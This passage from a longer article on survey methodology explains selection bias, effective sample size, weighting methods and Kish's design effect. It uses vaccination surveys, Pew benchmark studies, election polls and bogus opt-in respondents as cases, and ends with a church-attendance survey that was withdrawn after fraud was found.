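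Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024 with 60,000 respondents to the same study, now called the Cooperative Election Study. Among respondents whom official records confirmed as voters, the average correlation for Trump was −0.0030. Using all respondents, Chooi also calculated each state's effective sample size after accounting for selection bias. It was 13 for California's 4,035 respondents, 17 for Wyoming's 88, and between 12 and 22 for every state.

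The figures are similar even though California has 46 times as many respondents, because they are calculated from the survey's error rather than the number of respondents. The typical error on Trump's share was 13 points, which gives 0.25/0.13², or about 15. These estimates come from before the final weighting. The study's staff use the election result in that weighting, which makes the published data more accurate, but a pollster doesn't have that result before the election.

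### Three surveys of vaccination

Researchers can rarely measure a survey's total error outside an election, but they could for COVID-19 vaccination because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose. The largest, which Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 in each wave, and the third survey, by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, had about 1,000.

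By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the vaccination rate by 17 percentage points, Household Pulse by 14 and Axios-Ipsos by 4.2. The 95 percent confidence intervals from Axios-Ipsos included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size, after accounting for bias, was below 10.

Both large surveys invited people at random, so neither was strictly an opt-in sample. Facebook invited a random selection of its active users, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey sampled households for which it had an email address or mobile number. But Household Pulse invited about a million people per wave to get its 75,000 responses, so more than nine in ten of those invited selected themselves out. Axios-Ipsos used a probability-based panel, supplied tablets and internet access to members who had none, and got answers from about half of the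 people it invited.

The CDC's count has errors too, since states reported late and sometimes corrected their figures. Bradley and colleagues repeated the calculation assuming the count was off by 5 or 10 percent in either direction, and the two large surveys still did much worse than the small one. Smaller surveys aren't always accurate, though. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC's figure.

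The loss was greater still in India. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands*, found that the Indian version of the Facebook survey, with 25,000 responses a week, overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average and was typically only as accurate as a random sample of 2 people. Random selection clearly helped but did not prevent a large error. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people that used probability sampling was 14 points too high and as accurate as a random sample of 9.

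Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the American Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* that it overestimated vaccination but dispute the conclusions drawn from this. They say they designed the survey to detect changes over time and differences between places, and that Meng's formula covers only the error in a single average. They estimated that ranking the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did would have required a random sample of nearly 4,000 people on 27 March 2021, when the survey performed almost at its worst, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer.

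A survey that is 15 points too high in every state still ranks the states correctly, so it is fair to object to calling the data worthless. But the survey still overestimated how many Americans had been vaccinated, and Bradley and colleagues note that its operators had published such estimates. The bias grew during the spring, so the survey also exaggerated the speed of the campaign. Anyone reporting an effective sample size that accounts for bias therefore has to name the quantity it applies to.

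### What the formula cannot supply

Calculating ρ requires the true value. Everybody in the sample has an R of 1, so R doesn't vary within the sample and can't be correlated with the answers. Researchers therefore can't estimate ρ from their own respondents and use it to calculate the error and subtract it. Meng could calculate ρ only after the votes had been counted, and there is no equivalent count for a survey of attitudes or a study of which chatbot answer people prefer.

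The correlation also changes with the question. In the same 2016 survey, it averaged about −0.0045 for support for Trump and close to zero for support for Hillary Clinton. The two figures aren't equal and opposite because some respondents were undecided or chose other candidates. An accurate estimate on one question is therefore little evidence that the estimate on another will be accurate.

Even for a single question, ρ changes with the response rate. If every group's response rate doubles, the make-up of the sample and the bias in points stay the same, but f doubles, so the correlation must rise by a factor of about 1.4. This affects Meng's example because he took the correlation from a survey with about 36,000 confirmed voters out of 137 million people who voted. At that f, a correlation of −0.0045 corresponds to an error of roughly 14 points. If the 2.3 million pooled responses had the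 same error, they would have been equivalent to a simple random sample of about 13 people instead of 400. If the pollsters' weighting had removed most of that error, the equivalent sample would have been far larger. The figure of 400 illustrates the arithmetic well, but it isn't a measurement of the 2016 polls.

Meng suggests borrowing the correlation from an earlier, similar survey. Chooi tried this by using the 2016 correlation and turnout to correct the 2024 estimates, and the typical error on Trump's share fell from 13 points to 5. This was a favourable test because the two surveys had the same sponsor, panel company and candidate. Chooi warns that the correlation may shift in future elections, especially if the study changes how it samples.

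Finally, the formula assumes that recorded answers are true. If some respondents falsely claim to be vaccinated, the calculation attributes their errors to selection. Reinhart and Tibshirani consider this a serious flaw. Bradley and colleagues accept that ρ then loses its meaning as a correlation, but point out that their effective sample sizes remain valid because they calculate those sizes from the total error.

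### How weighting methods work

Researchers who don't know the true value can still compare their respondents with the population on characteristics such as age and education. If a group makes up 50 percent of the population and 20 percent of the sample, each of its members gets a weight of 50/20, or 2.5. Five methods are common, and they differ in the population data they require and in when researchers apply them.

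The vendor applies quotas before the interviews, turning away further volunteers once a group is full. The sample then has the right proportions without large weights, at least for the characteristics that have quotas.

Raking adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until the sample matches the population on each. Suppose 100 respondents include 40 younger men, 20 older men, 20 younger women and 20 older women, and the population is half male and half younger. Men are 60 percent of the sample, so the researcher multiplies their weights by 50/60 and women's by 50/40. This balances the sexes but leaves younger people at 58.3 percent. Multiplying their weights by 50/58.3 and older people's by 50/41.7 balances the ages but leaves men at 48.6 percent. After a few more rounds, both sex and age match the population. Raking needs only the population totals for each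 characteristic, so a researcher can take age from one source and party affiliation from another. However, combinations of characteristics, such as older women, may still be out of proportion.

The Cooperative Election Study uses matching to select its sample. For each adult it draws from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, it picks the most similar member of YouGov's pool, measuring similarity with a distance that combines characteristics such as sex and race. It leaves out volunteers who are not matched to anyone.

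Propensity weighting puts quasi-randomisation into practice, so its results depend on the characteristics used to estimate each person's chance of taking part. According to *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* (2023), the first stage of Facebook's weighting used age and gender to predict which of its users would respond.

Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, is a form of model-based inference. The researcher divides the population into many small groups, for instance by each combination of age, sex, education and state, and fits a model that predicts the share of yes answers in each. Some groups may have few or no respondents, so the model pulls each group's estimate towards those of similar groups. If three out of four respondents in a group say yes and similar groups suggest 50 percent, the estimate might be 53 percent. With 300 out of 400,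 it would be about 74 percent, because the group's own answers count for much more. (Both figures assume that similar groups typically differ by about 10 points.) The researcher then averages the estimates, weighting each group by its share of the population. MRP can handle far more groups than simple weighting.

### What all five methods assume

Each method either adjusts groups to the right proportions or predicts the results those proportions would give. None can change who took part within a group, so they all assume non-informative selection, meaning that participants answer as non-participants in the same group would.

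A hypothetical survey measures the share of people who bank online. Half the population has low education, and 30 percent of this group bank online. The other half has high education, and 60 percent of them do, so the true share is 45 percent. The survey attracts 1,000 volunteers, of whom only 200 have low education.

If the volunteers in each group are typical of that group, weighting corrects the estimate, as it did in the earlier example of younger and older adults. Each volunteer with low education gets a weight of 2.5 and each of the others gets 0.625 (50/80), which moves the estimate from 54 percent to 45 percent.

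Now suppose that people with little education who join online panels are unusually comfortable with computers, and 70 percent of them bank online. The raw share is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 60, or 62 percent. The weighted share is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 60, or 65 percent. Weighting increases the error from 17 points to 20 because it gives more weight to the volunteers who are least like the people they represent.

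The researcher would see nothing wrong in the second case, because the weighted sample matches the population exactly on education. The adjustment moved the result by only 3 points, which might even look reassuring. A developer who weights crowdworkers by age likewise assumes that a 65-year-old who rates chatbot answers for pay judges them as other 65-year-olds would.

Only 14 percent of Household Pulse's raw respondents in late March 2021 had no education beyond high school, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The Census Bureau weighted by education, race, age, sex and state, which raised that share to 39 percent. The survey still overestimated vaccination by 14 points in May. Unless a great many people misreported, vaccinated Americans must have been more likely to respond than unvaccinated ones of the same age, race and education. Bradley and colleagues suggest political party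 and rural residence as possible reasons, since the bureau weighted for neither.

The Facebook survey's weights also left out education and race. People with no more than a high-school education made up 21 percent of the weighted sample. To separate the effect of weighting from that of recruitment, Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of Axios-Ipsos using only Facebook's variables, age and gender. Its error grew by 1 point, to 2 points, while the Facebook survey was 11 points off in the same period. Most of the difference between the two surveys therefore came from who took part.

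### Kish's design effect

Weights make estimates more variable, because a few people with large weights can move the result. Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, proposed a simple measure of this cost:

design effect = 1 + (standard deviation of the weights / average weight)²

Dividing the average squared weight by the square of the average weight gives the same number. In the online banking survey, the average weight is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625, or 1. The average squared weight is 0.2 × 6.25 + 0.8 × 0.39, or 1.56. The variance is therefore about 1.56 times what it would be with equal weights. This gives the 1,000 volunteers an effective sample size of 1,000/1.56, or 640, which reflects only the random variation from sampling and unequal weights. The margin of error is 3.9 points, compared with 3.1 for an unweighted sample.

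The margin is 3.9 points whether the weighted estimate is exactly right or 20 points off, because the formula accounts for the weights but not for who is missing. If the estimate is 20 points off, an effective sample size that also counted bias would be about 6. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for estimating figures for small regions from volunteer data, draws the same distinction between Kish's measure, which reflects only the weights, and Meng's, which also reflects bias.

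The Facebook vaccine survey had a design effect of 1.4 to 1.5, so Kish's formula gives its 250,000 weekly responses an effective sample size of roughly 170,000. Accounting for bias reduces that to fewer than 10. Household Pulse had a design effect of 4.4 to 4.8, which reduces its 75,000 responses to an effective sample size of about 16,000. Despite this large reduction, its intervals missed the CDC's figure in almost every wave.

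Meng's formula also works for weighted estimates. Kish's effective sample size replaces n, and ρ becomes the correlation between the answer and each person's weight, with a weight of zero for people who didn't take part. Weighting always reduces the effective sample size, so it helps only if it reduces the correlation enough to make up for that. In the second banking case, it increased both bias and variance.

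### Pew's experiment with 30,000 volunteers

In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) tested how much bias weighting removes in practice. They bought more than 10,000 interviews from each of three opt-in vendors, which all used the same quotas. The questionnaire included 24 questions for which high-quality government surveys provided benchmarks (trusted outside figures). The researchers repeatedly drew random subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 people, weighted each by raking, matching, propensity weighting or a combination, and compared the results with the benchmarks.

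Before weighting, the estimates were off by an average of 8.4 points. No weighting procedure reduced the average error below 6 points, so even the best one removed only about 30 percent of the bias.

Larger samples reduced the modelled margin of error but hardly reduced the total error, which counts both bias and scatter. When Pew Research Center raked its samples on demographic and political characteristics, the margin fell from 1.9 points at 2,000 interviews to 0.5 at 8,000, while the total error fell only from 6.5 to 6.3 points.

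The fall to 0.5 is probably exaggerated. Quadrupling a sample should halve its margin of error, to about 0.95 points here. But any two subsamples of 8,000 drawn from the same 10,000 people share most of their members, so their results are more alike than those of two separate surveys would be. This doesn't affect the finding on total error, because nearly all of that error is bias.

The choice of characteristics to adjust for mattered more than the choice of method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the basic demographics reduced the average bias by a further 1.4 points, while replacing raking with a more complex method never reduced bias by more than 0.3 points. Matching on its own did worse than raking in small samples, by one point at 2,000 interviews, because it had few volunteers to choose from. According to Pew Research Center, matching did better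 than raking only from 3,500 interviews upwards, and at 8,000 interviews it discarded 6,500 of them.

The averages hide large differences between topics. Estimates of political engagement were off by 22.3 points before weighting. Demographic weights removed 2.9 points, and adding political characteristics brought the total removed to 11.7, leaving an error of 10.6. For personal finance, the added characteristics made the estimates slightly worse. Weighting on a characteristic helps when it is related both to whether people take part and to how they answer. People who follow politics closely are more likely to join survey panels and more likely to vote, so weighting by voter registration corrects part of their overrepresentation, but registration has little to do with whether somebody has savings.

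The choice of weighting variables also changed estimates of opinions, which have no benchmark to check them against. Estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health-care law, was 51 percent after demographic weighting and 46 percent when the researchers added the political characteristics. That 5-point difference between two defensible sets of weights is more than twice the modelled margin of error for a 2,000-person sample.

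Mercer and colleagues did not test MRP, which they considered inefficient for surveys on many topics because each question needs a separate model. *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a blog post about their report, agrees with most of it but defends complex methods because they let researchers adjust for more variables. The two views are compatible, since Pew gave every method the same characteristics and its experiment could not show a gain from using more of them. But MRP can only use characteristics whose distribution in the population is known or can be estimated. Government surveys in the United States don't record party, ideology or religion, so Pew had to take those figures from other surveys and fill the gaps with a statistical model before weighting by them.

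## How accurate opt-in samples have been against known figures

A sample's answers alone can't show how biased it is, so researchers test opt-in samples on questions for which they already know the population figure. In a benchmark study, they give several samples the same questionnaire, weight the answers, and compare each estimate with the known figure, or benchmark. The benchmark usually comes from a large government survey or from administrative records such as vote counts.

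### How the comparison works

Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, use an invented example to show how they measure a sample's error. A survey finds that 15 percent of adults smoke every day, 8 percent smoke on some days, 19 percent used to smoke and 55 percent never did, while the government's figures are 9, 3, 22 and 63 percent. The survey is off by 6, 5, 3 and 8 points, so its average error on smoking is 5.5 points. The average of these errors across all questions is the sample's overall error.

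That average can hide a very bad estimate. A survey that is 5 points off on each of four questions has the same average error as one that is 1 point off on three of them and 17 points off on the fourth. MacInnis and Krosnick (2019), in *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples*, therefore square the errors, average them and take the square root, which gives 5 points for the first survey and 8.5 for the second.

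Benchmark studies mostly test facts about people's work, health and households, because there are no official figures for attitudes. An accurate estimate of home ownership is weak evidence that the same sample would be accurate about opinions. Researchers also can't test a sample on anything they used to weight it, because the weights force the sample to match the known figures.

Benchmarks also have errors. Mercer and Lau excluded voter turnout from their comparison of subgroups because the Census Bureau's voting survey, the obvious source, substantially overestimates turnout among racial minorities. An error of a point or two in the benchmark hardly matters when a sample is off by 12 points, but it could reverse the ranking of two samples whose errors are nearly equal.

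### Pew's comparison of six samples

Mercer and Lau's study for Pew Research Center is the most detailed recent comparison. They interviewed 29,937 American adults in June and July 2021, about 5,000 from each of three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples. All three opt-in vendors used the same quotas for age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education. Mercer and Lau weighted all six samples the same way and compared the results with 28 benchmark variables.

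The probability-based panels had average errors of 2.3, 3.0 and 2.5 points, or 2.6 overall. The opt-in samples had average errors of 6.4, 6.1 and 5.0 points, or 5.8 overall. If the true share were 50 percent, a simple random sample of 5,000 people who all responded would be off by about 0.6 points on average. Both kinds of sample therefore had far more error than random selection alone would produce, and the opt-in samples had about twice as much as the panels.

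Mercer and Lau's chapter on estimates for all adults reports 28 variables for three opt-in samples and three samples from the panels, or 84 results of each kind. The average error exceeded 5 points in 43 of the opt-in results and 9 of the panel results. The opt-in samples overestimated the share of adults who had received food stamps by 16 points on average and the share who had received Social Security by 15. They underestimated the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12.

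Turnout in the 2020 election was an exception. All three panels overestimated it by 8 or 9 points, while two opt-in samples came within 1 point and the third was 3 points too high. Mercer and Lau attribute the panels' error to having too many politically and civically engaged members, even after weighting that included volunteering and voter registration. Both kinds of sample were accurate on how people had voted.

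Subgroups differed more than the difference between the overall averages suggests. The figures below come from Mercer and Lau's chapter on subgroups and cover the 25 variables with a benchmark for each group.

| Group | Average error, opt-in samples | Average error, probability-based panels |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 29 | 11.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Ages 30 to 64 | 7.5 points | between 1.7 and 2.6 points |
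| Ages 65 and over | 2.6 points | between 1.7 and 2.6 points |
| Hispanic adults | 10.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 7.2 points | 3.8 points |
| Non-Hispanic White adults | 5.8 points | between 1.7 and 2.6 points |
| High school education or less | 6.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Some college education | 6.0 points | between 1.7 and 2.6 points |

The accuracy of the opt-in samples varied little by education but greatly by age. Among people over 65, they were nearly as accurate as the panels, but among people under 30 they had about three times the panels' error. Their estimates were worst for young and Hispanic respondents, whom opt-in vendors advertise as cheap to reach in large numbers. Mercer and Lau think that false answers, including false claims to be young or Hispanic, explain much of this.

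The study has only three samples of each kind, so its results are better evidence about those six samples than about the whole market. If the kind of sample made no difference, the three panels would still rank in the top three by chance one time in 20. Mercer and Lau also caution that other benchmarks or another weighting scheme might have changed the samples' relative accuracy.

### Earlier comparisons

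The result agrees with most earlier research. Yeager and colleagues (2011) used surveys from 2004 and 18 benchmarks, and found that random samples were more accurate than opt-in samples. MacInnis and Krosnick repeated the comparison in 2012 with about 40 benchmark variables. Random samples interviewed by telephone or online were the most accurate, followed by panels that mixed random recruits with volunteers, and then opt-in panels. Weighting by demographics did not change the order. Cornesse and colleagues (2020) reviewed the published comparisons and also concluded that random samples were generally more accurate.

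Pew Research Center concluded in *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* (2016) that the choice of opt-in vendor matters, so it is risky to apply an average for all opt-in samples to a particular one.

### The 2022 Collaborative Midterm Survey

A large academic survey gave less one-sided results. In *The Need for a Recurring Large-Scale Benchmarking Survey*, Enns, Barry and colleagues (2024) analysed the 2022 Collaborative Midterm Survey, funded by the US National Science Foundation. Its 19,820 respondents were interviewed around the November elections. The samples meant to represent all adults came from a probability-based panel (2,882 people), random samples of addresses (494) and of telephone numbers (274), two opt-in panels (4,049 together) and two combinations of opt-in sources (5,597). The other 6,524 people came from lists of registered voters and were contacted by post or text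 message. Enns and colleagues weighted each sample by race, education, age, gender and region, and compared the results with three benchmarks.

Republicans won 51.4 percent of the two-party vote for the House of Representatives. The random samples of adults came closest, with an estimate of 51.2 percent, followed by the opt-in samples at 48.8 percent. The registered-voter samples were also probability samples, but their estimate of 44.8 percent was the least accurate, almost 7 points too low. Random selection alone therefore did not indicate how accurate a sample would be.

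The opt-in samples were somewhat more accurate than the random ones on the number of children born since 2012, but less accurate on internet access. Three of the four opt-in samples underestimated the share of households that pay for internet access, and weighting made this worse.

Enns and colleagues also repeatedly drew 1,000 respondents from a mix of random and opt-in samples, varying the proportions. The estimate of births was closest to the truth with about 30 percent from random samples and 70 percent from opt-in samples, while the estimate of internet access was closest with random samples alone. These results probably don't show what proportions to use in other surveys, because the error of a mixture is roughly the weighted average of the samples' errors. If one sample is 7 points too high and another is 3 points too low, taking 30 percent from the first and 70 percent from the second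 cancels the errors, but choosing those proportions requires knowing both errors in advance.

The survey has only three benchmarks, and its lead author, Peter Enns, co-founded the survey firm Verasight. But it includes more kinds of sample than Pew's, and its data are public, so others can check the analysis.

### Elections

Opt-in samples have their best record in election polls, though election polls in general are not especially accurate. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues (2018) found a typical error of about 3.5 points in the 4,221 state-level polls behind the proposal to double the stated margin. A poll of 800 people usually reports a margin of 3.5 points, which only one poll in 20 should exceed. With a typical error that large, about one in three would exceed it.

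Part of the error was common to all polls of the same race, and this shared part averaged about 2 points. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) estimates that polls overstated Democratic support by about 2 points in both the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections.

Opt-in polls did well in the 2020 election compared with other polls. In Enns and Rothschild's analysis of 355 polls, surveys that combined random and opt-in samples were the most accurate, followed by opt-in surveys and then probability surveys, which had an average error of 6 points. Verasight's *Revisiting the Gold Standard of Polling* (2023) states that Enns and Rothschild both worked for Verasight. Data for Progress' *All That Glitters is Not Gold* likewise found no reason to treat live telephone polls as a gold standard in 2020, although it compared ways of interviewing people rather than ways of selecting them.

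In 2024, the sampling method made little difference to the accuracy of election polls. AAPOR's *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (2025) covers 611 results from polls in the last two weeks of the campaign. Their average error was 3.3 points on the lead, or about 1.7 points on each candidate's share, compared with 5.3 points on the lead in 2020. AAPOR found no consistent relation between sampling method and error, and polls that sampled from voter lists sometimes did slightly worse than opt-in polls. Enns and Marshall report that probability polls were 0.9 points more accurate in 2024, but that opt-in polls were 1 point more accurate among firms that met certain data transparency standards. Because the difference is small and reverses with the choice of firms, it is poor evidence that either method is more accurate.

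These comparisons test a pollster's whole procedure, including its weights and its guess about who will vote. Pollsters can weight by how people voted last time, which predicts how they will vote next time better than almost anything else. Suppose the last election was a tie, 95 percent of each party's voters will stay loyal, and 60 percent of a sample voted Democratic last time. The unweighted sample puts the Democrats at 59 percent (0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 5). Weighting by past vote corrects the estimate to 50 percent. The same weights would barely improve an estimate of how many people have a food allergy.

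AAPOR's findings fit this explanation. Polls in 2024 agreed closely on the lead but varied widely on how particular groups voted, and they overstated Hispanic support for Kamala Harris. Weighting by political variables brought the estimated lead close to the result but did not make the rest of the sample accurate. An opt-in pollster's good election record is therefore limited evidence that its surveys on other subjects are accurate, because those subjects may have no comparably strong predictor.

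### The dispute between NORC and Verasight

Two survey organisations published opposite conclusions about this evidence in 2026. Bilgen and Dutwin (2026) write in a NORC brief, *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, that "the overwhelming evidence" shows that probability methods are consistently more accurate. Enns and Marshall of Verasight reply that this evidence is out of date and that the type of sample no longer indicates whether a survey is accurate.

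Bilgen and Dutwin cite five works for their claim, the latest being the review by Cornesse and colleagues. Jon Krosnick, who led or joined many of the early comparisons, wrote or co-wrote four of the five, and Dutwin co-wrote the review, so the works are less independent of one another than they appear. Enns and Marshall add that the newest data in the review come from 2012, when one opt-in sample was drawn from ordinary website traffic and some vendors offered participants only a chance to win prizes.

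The age of the data weakens the case less than Enns and Marshall suggest. They point out that the 2012 telephone survey had a response rate of 15 percent, far above today's. But they acknowledge in an endnote that the probability-based internet panel in the same study had a rate of 2 percent, and MacInnis and Krosnick still ranked it among the most accurate samples. A low response rate may still make other panels inaccurate.

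Newer studies exist too. Langer lists several from 2021 to 2025 that found opt-in samples less accurate, including work by Lehdonvirta, Lavrakas and Rohr, and Enns and Marshall discuss only the Pew study among the recent comparisons that went against opt-in samples. (Langer's list is a little generous, since it includes the study of vaccination surveys by Bradley and colleagues, in which the two large surveys had invited people at random.)

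Enns and Marshall object that two of the Pew study's three opt-in samples used marketplaces, and that all three used simple quotas instead of more sophisticated methods such as matching. They are right that the study can't show how the best opt-in vendors perform. But Enns has also reported that many prominent firms outsource their recruitment, so samples like Pew's may be close to what an ordinary customer receives. If so, Pew's average is a reasonable guide to a sample of unknown origin, though a poor one to a carefully matched sample.

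The examples on Verasight's side have a similar weakness. Enns is an author of three of the five works that the reply cites for accurate opt-in surveys, and examples of success don't show how often such surveys fail. The reply's examples of bad probability surveys don't show how often those fail either. One of them had Joe Biden ahead by 20.8 points two weeks before the 2020 election, more than 16 points above his final margin.

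Both organisations have a commercial interest in this question. Dutwin heads AmeriSpeak, NORC's probability-based panel, and the brief ends by recommending it. *It's Time to Be Honest About the Limitations of Nonprobability Survey Panels* (Dutwin, 2025) also recommends it. Verasight sells both kinds of sample and benefits if customers stop treating random selection as a mark of quality.

NORC's practice is also less strict than its brief, which says that there is "only one choice: probability sampling". NORC sells a service called TrueNorth that combines AmeriSpeak with opt-in samples, and its 2024 VoteCast election survey also included volunteers (AP-NORC, 2025). NORC could reasonably reply that it uses the random sample to correct the volunteers, but it would then be conceding that opt-in samples can be useful.

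Both organisations claim more than the evidence supports. On questions about people's lives, probability-based panels have usually been more accurate than the opt-in samples researchers tested. In recent elections, they have not been reliably more accurate. It is still uncertain how the best current opt-in vendors compare on subjects other than elections, because the studies that favour them are few and come mostly from people with a stake in the result.

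### What a fair test would need

A fair test would need many more vendors. Interviewing 5,000 people per sample makes each vendor's estimate precise, but with only three vendors, the results depend heavily on which ones are chosen. Jerit and Barabas (2023) stress that opt-in methods vary widely and that it is hard to trace how a respondent reached a survey. The test should therefore include both cheap marketplaces and expensive matched samples, and report them separately. It should also weight every sample twice, once with a common method to isolate the effect of recruitment, and once with the vendor's own method, since that is what customers buy.

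The organisers should fix the benchmarks before collecting any data and keep them secret from the vendors. Otherwise a vendor could weight its sample on something closely related to the test questions. They should also choose benchmarks from many subjects, because the ranking in the Midterm Survey changed with each of its three benchmarks. Naming the vendors would help customers, but Pew masked the names, and MacInnis and Krosnick promised anonymity to get firms to take part. An independent funder could make disclosure a condition of payment. Enns and colleagues propose a large government-funded survey that would repeat such tests regularly, which would also address the complaint that the evidence is always out of date.

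Response and completion rates are not a substitute for comparing a sample with known figures. For a probability-based panel, researchers calculate the cumulative response rate by multiplying the rates at each stage. If 5 percent of the invited people join, 60 percent of those remain members and 70 percent of those answer a survey, the cumulative rate is 2.1 percent. An opt-in panel can report only the last stage. In the Midterm Survey, one opt-in vendor's completion rate of 80.7 percent is therefore not comparable with the probability-based panel's response rate of 2.2 percent. SSRS's *AAPOR Task Force Report on Data Quality Metrics for Online Samples* announces a report that proposes other measures and discusses whether measures designed for probability-based panels can be used for opt-in ones.

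### From an average error to a new question

Most surveys ask about things that have no benchmark. Pew's average error of 5.8 points is too narrow to use as a margin of error for them, because many estimates miss by more than the average. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times their average size, so an average of 5.8 points implies a margin of error (1.96 standard deviations) of about 14 points. The panels' average of 2.6 points implies a margin of about 6, while the usual formula gives 1.4 for a sample of 5,000.

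The 14-point margin is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the new question resembles a random pick from Pew's 28 variables and that the new sample resembles Pew's three. Neither is guaranteed for an opinion question. The error might be smaller, as it was for vote choice, or larger. Among respondents under 30, the average error was nearly twice as large. The average error also doesn't show whether an estimate is too high or too low, so a researcher can't simply subtract it from the estimate.

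Enns and Marshall advise customers to ask how a firm's earlier surveys compared with known figures. This is more useful than a general average if the earlier questions were close to the new one. A researcher can also add a few benchmark questions on related subjects to the survey. A large error on these questions is a good reason to distrust the sample, but a small error is less reassuring, because volunteers may resemble everyone else in their internet access and still differ in what they think of a chatbot's answers. For studies of attitudes to technology, Enns and colleagues recommend recruiting at least part of the sample at random, because their opt-in respondents had unusual internet access.

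## Careless, fraudulent and automated respondents

Some of the error that benchmark studies find in opt-in samples comes from false answers by respondents who click without reading, lie about themselves to qualify for a reward, or let software answer for them. Margins of error do not account for this kind of measurement error.

### How a few false answers inflate a rare trait

Suppose 1 percent of a population hold some extreme view, and 4 percent of a survey's respondents pick yes or no at random. If b is the share of respondents who answer falsely, then:

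reported share = (1 − b) × true share + b × (share of false respondents who say yes)

If 1 percent of genuine respondents hold a view and 4 percent of the sample answers a yes-or-no question at random, the survey will report 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 50, or about 3 percent. With 1,000 respondents the margin of error is about 1 point, so the interval runs from roughly 2 to 4 percent and excludes the true figure. Two-thirds of the people who appear to hold the view answered at random. If the false respondents said yes to everything, the survey would report 5 percent.

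Careless respondents who answer a yes-or-no question at random split about evenly, so their errors cancel out only when the true share is near 50 percent. When a trait is rare, nearly all the errors come from people who lack it but report having it, which inflates the estimate.

The same arithmetic applies when raters look for a rare harm. If 1 percent of a chatbot's responses are dangerous, and careless raters supply 4 percent of the judgements and flag half of what they see, the developer records about 3 percent as dangerous. If the developer then halves the true rate to 0.5 percent, the recorded rate falls only to about 2.5 percent, which makes the improvement look much smaller than it is.

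A developer has two remedies that a pollster lacks. The developer can have three raters judge each response and take the majority, which lowers the recorded rate to 1.1 percent because two careless flags rarely fall on the same response. This works only if the raters' mistakes are independent, and the majority will also outvote a careful rater who alone notices a real danger. The developer can also plant plainly harmless responses. If raters flag 2 percent of those, a recorded rate of 3 percent implies a true rate of about 1 percent, provided raters make no more mistakes on the real responses, which are usually harder to judge.

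### Pew's work on bogus respondents

Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley et al., 2020) draws on more than 60,000 interviews from three opt-in sources, one crowdworker platform and two panels recruited from random addresses. It classifies respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, gave several written answers unrelated to the questions, or approved of everything. Bogus respondents made up 4 to 6 percent of the opt-in samples, 7 percent of the crowdworker sample and 1 percent of the address-based samples.

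These respondents did not answer at random. Some 78 percent approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, and 84 percent approved of Barack Obama's health-care law. These figures are high partly because approving of everything was one of the criteria for classifying a respondent as bogus. But even excluding those who approved of everything, 80 percent of the people who took the survey more than once approved of the health-care law, compared with about half of the public. Some bogus respondents wrote answers that looked like product reviews, apparently mistaking the poll for market research. Removing all the bogus cases lowered the share who thought the country was heading in the right direction by 2 percentage points in the opt-in sources and 4 among crowdworkers.

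Bogus respondents also claim to be young or Hispanic more often than other respondents do. Vendors want people in these groups, so the claim may help someone qualify for a survey, and anyone who answers yes to every question will say yes to one about Hispanic origin. In the 2020 study, 30 percent of bogus cases identified as Hispanic, compared with 16 percent of American adults who actually were. If 5 percent of a sample is bogus and the rest mirrors the population, about 9 percent of the respondents who identify as Hispanic are bogus, compared with 4 percent of the other respondents.

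Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a 2022 experiment in which 24 percent of opt-in respondents who said they were Hispanic claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 12 percent of those who said they were under 30. It also discusses an opt-in poll that made headlines in December 2023 by finding that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew asked its own probability-based panel the same question a month later and found 3 percent.

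Suppose 3 percent is right and false answers explain the whole difference. Then about 18 percent of the opt-in poll's under-30s were bogus respondents if all the bogus respondents agreed with the statement, or about 36 percent if half of them did. But genuine young volunteers may also differ from other young people, and comparing two totals can't separate that effect from false answers. The submarine question is better evidence of false answers, because hardly anyone in any group has a submarine licence.

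### The withdrawn church survey and a criminal case

In 2024 YouGov surveyed about 13,000 adults for the Bible Society, a Christian charity, and found that 12 percent went to church at least once a month, up from 8 percent in 2018. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points. The rise seemed especially large among the young. But the British Social Attitudes survey, which samples at random, showed no such rise. According to Pew Research Center, it found that 8 percent of 18- to 34-year-olds were Christian churchgoers in 2018 and 6 percent in 2024.

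David Voas, a social scientist at University College London, said that experts had warned the Bible Society about bogus respondents for most of a year. Religion News Service (2026) reports that he also said the society had declined to let other researchers study the data. YouGov eventually rechecked the survey with newer tools and found a higher rate of fraudulent respondents than in its other polls of the time, "enough to make a few points difference to the key result". The Bible Society withdrew its report on 26 March 2026.

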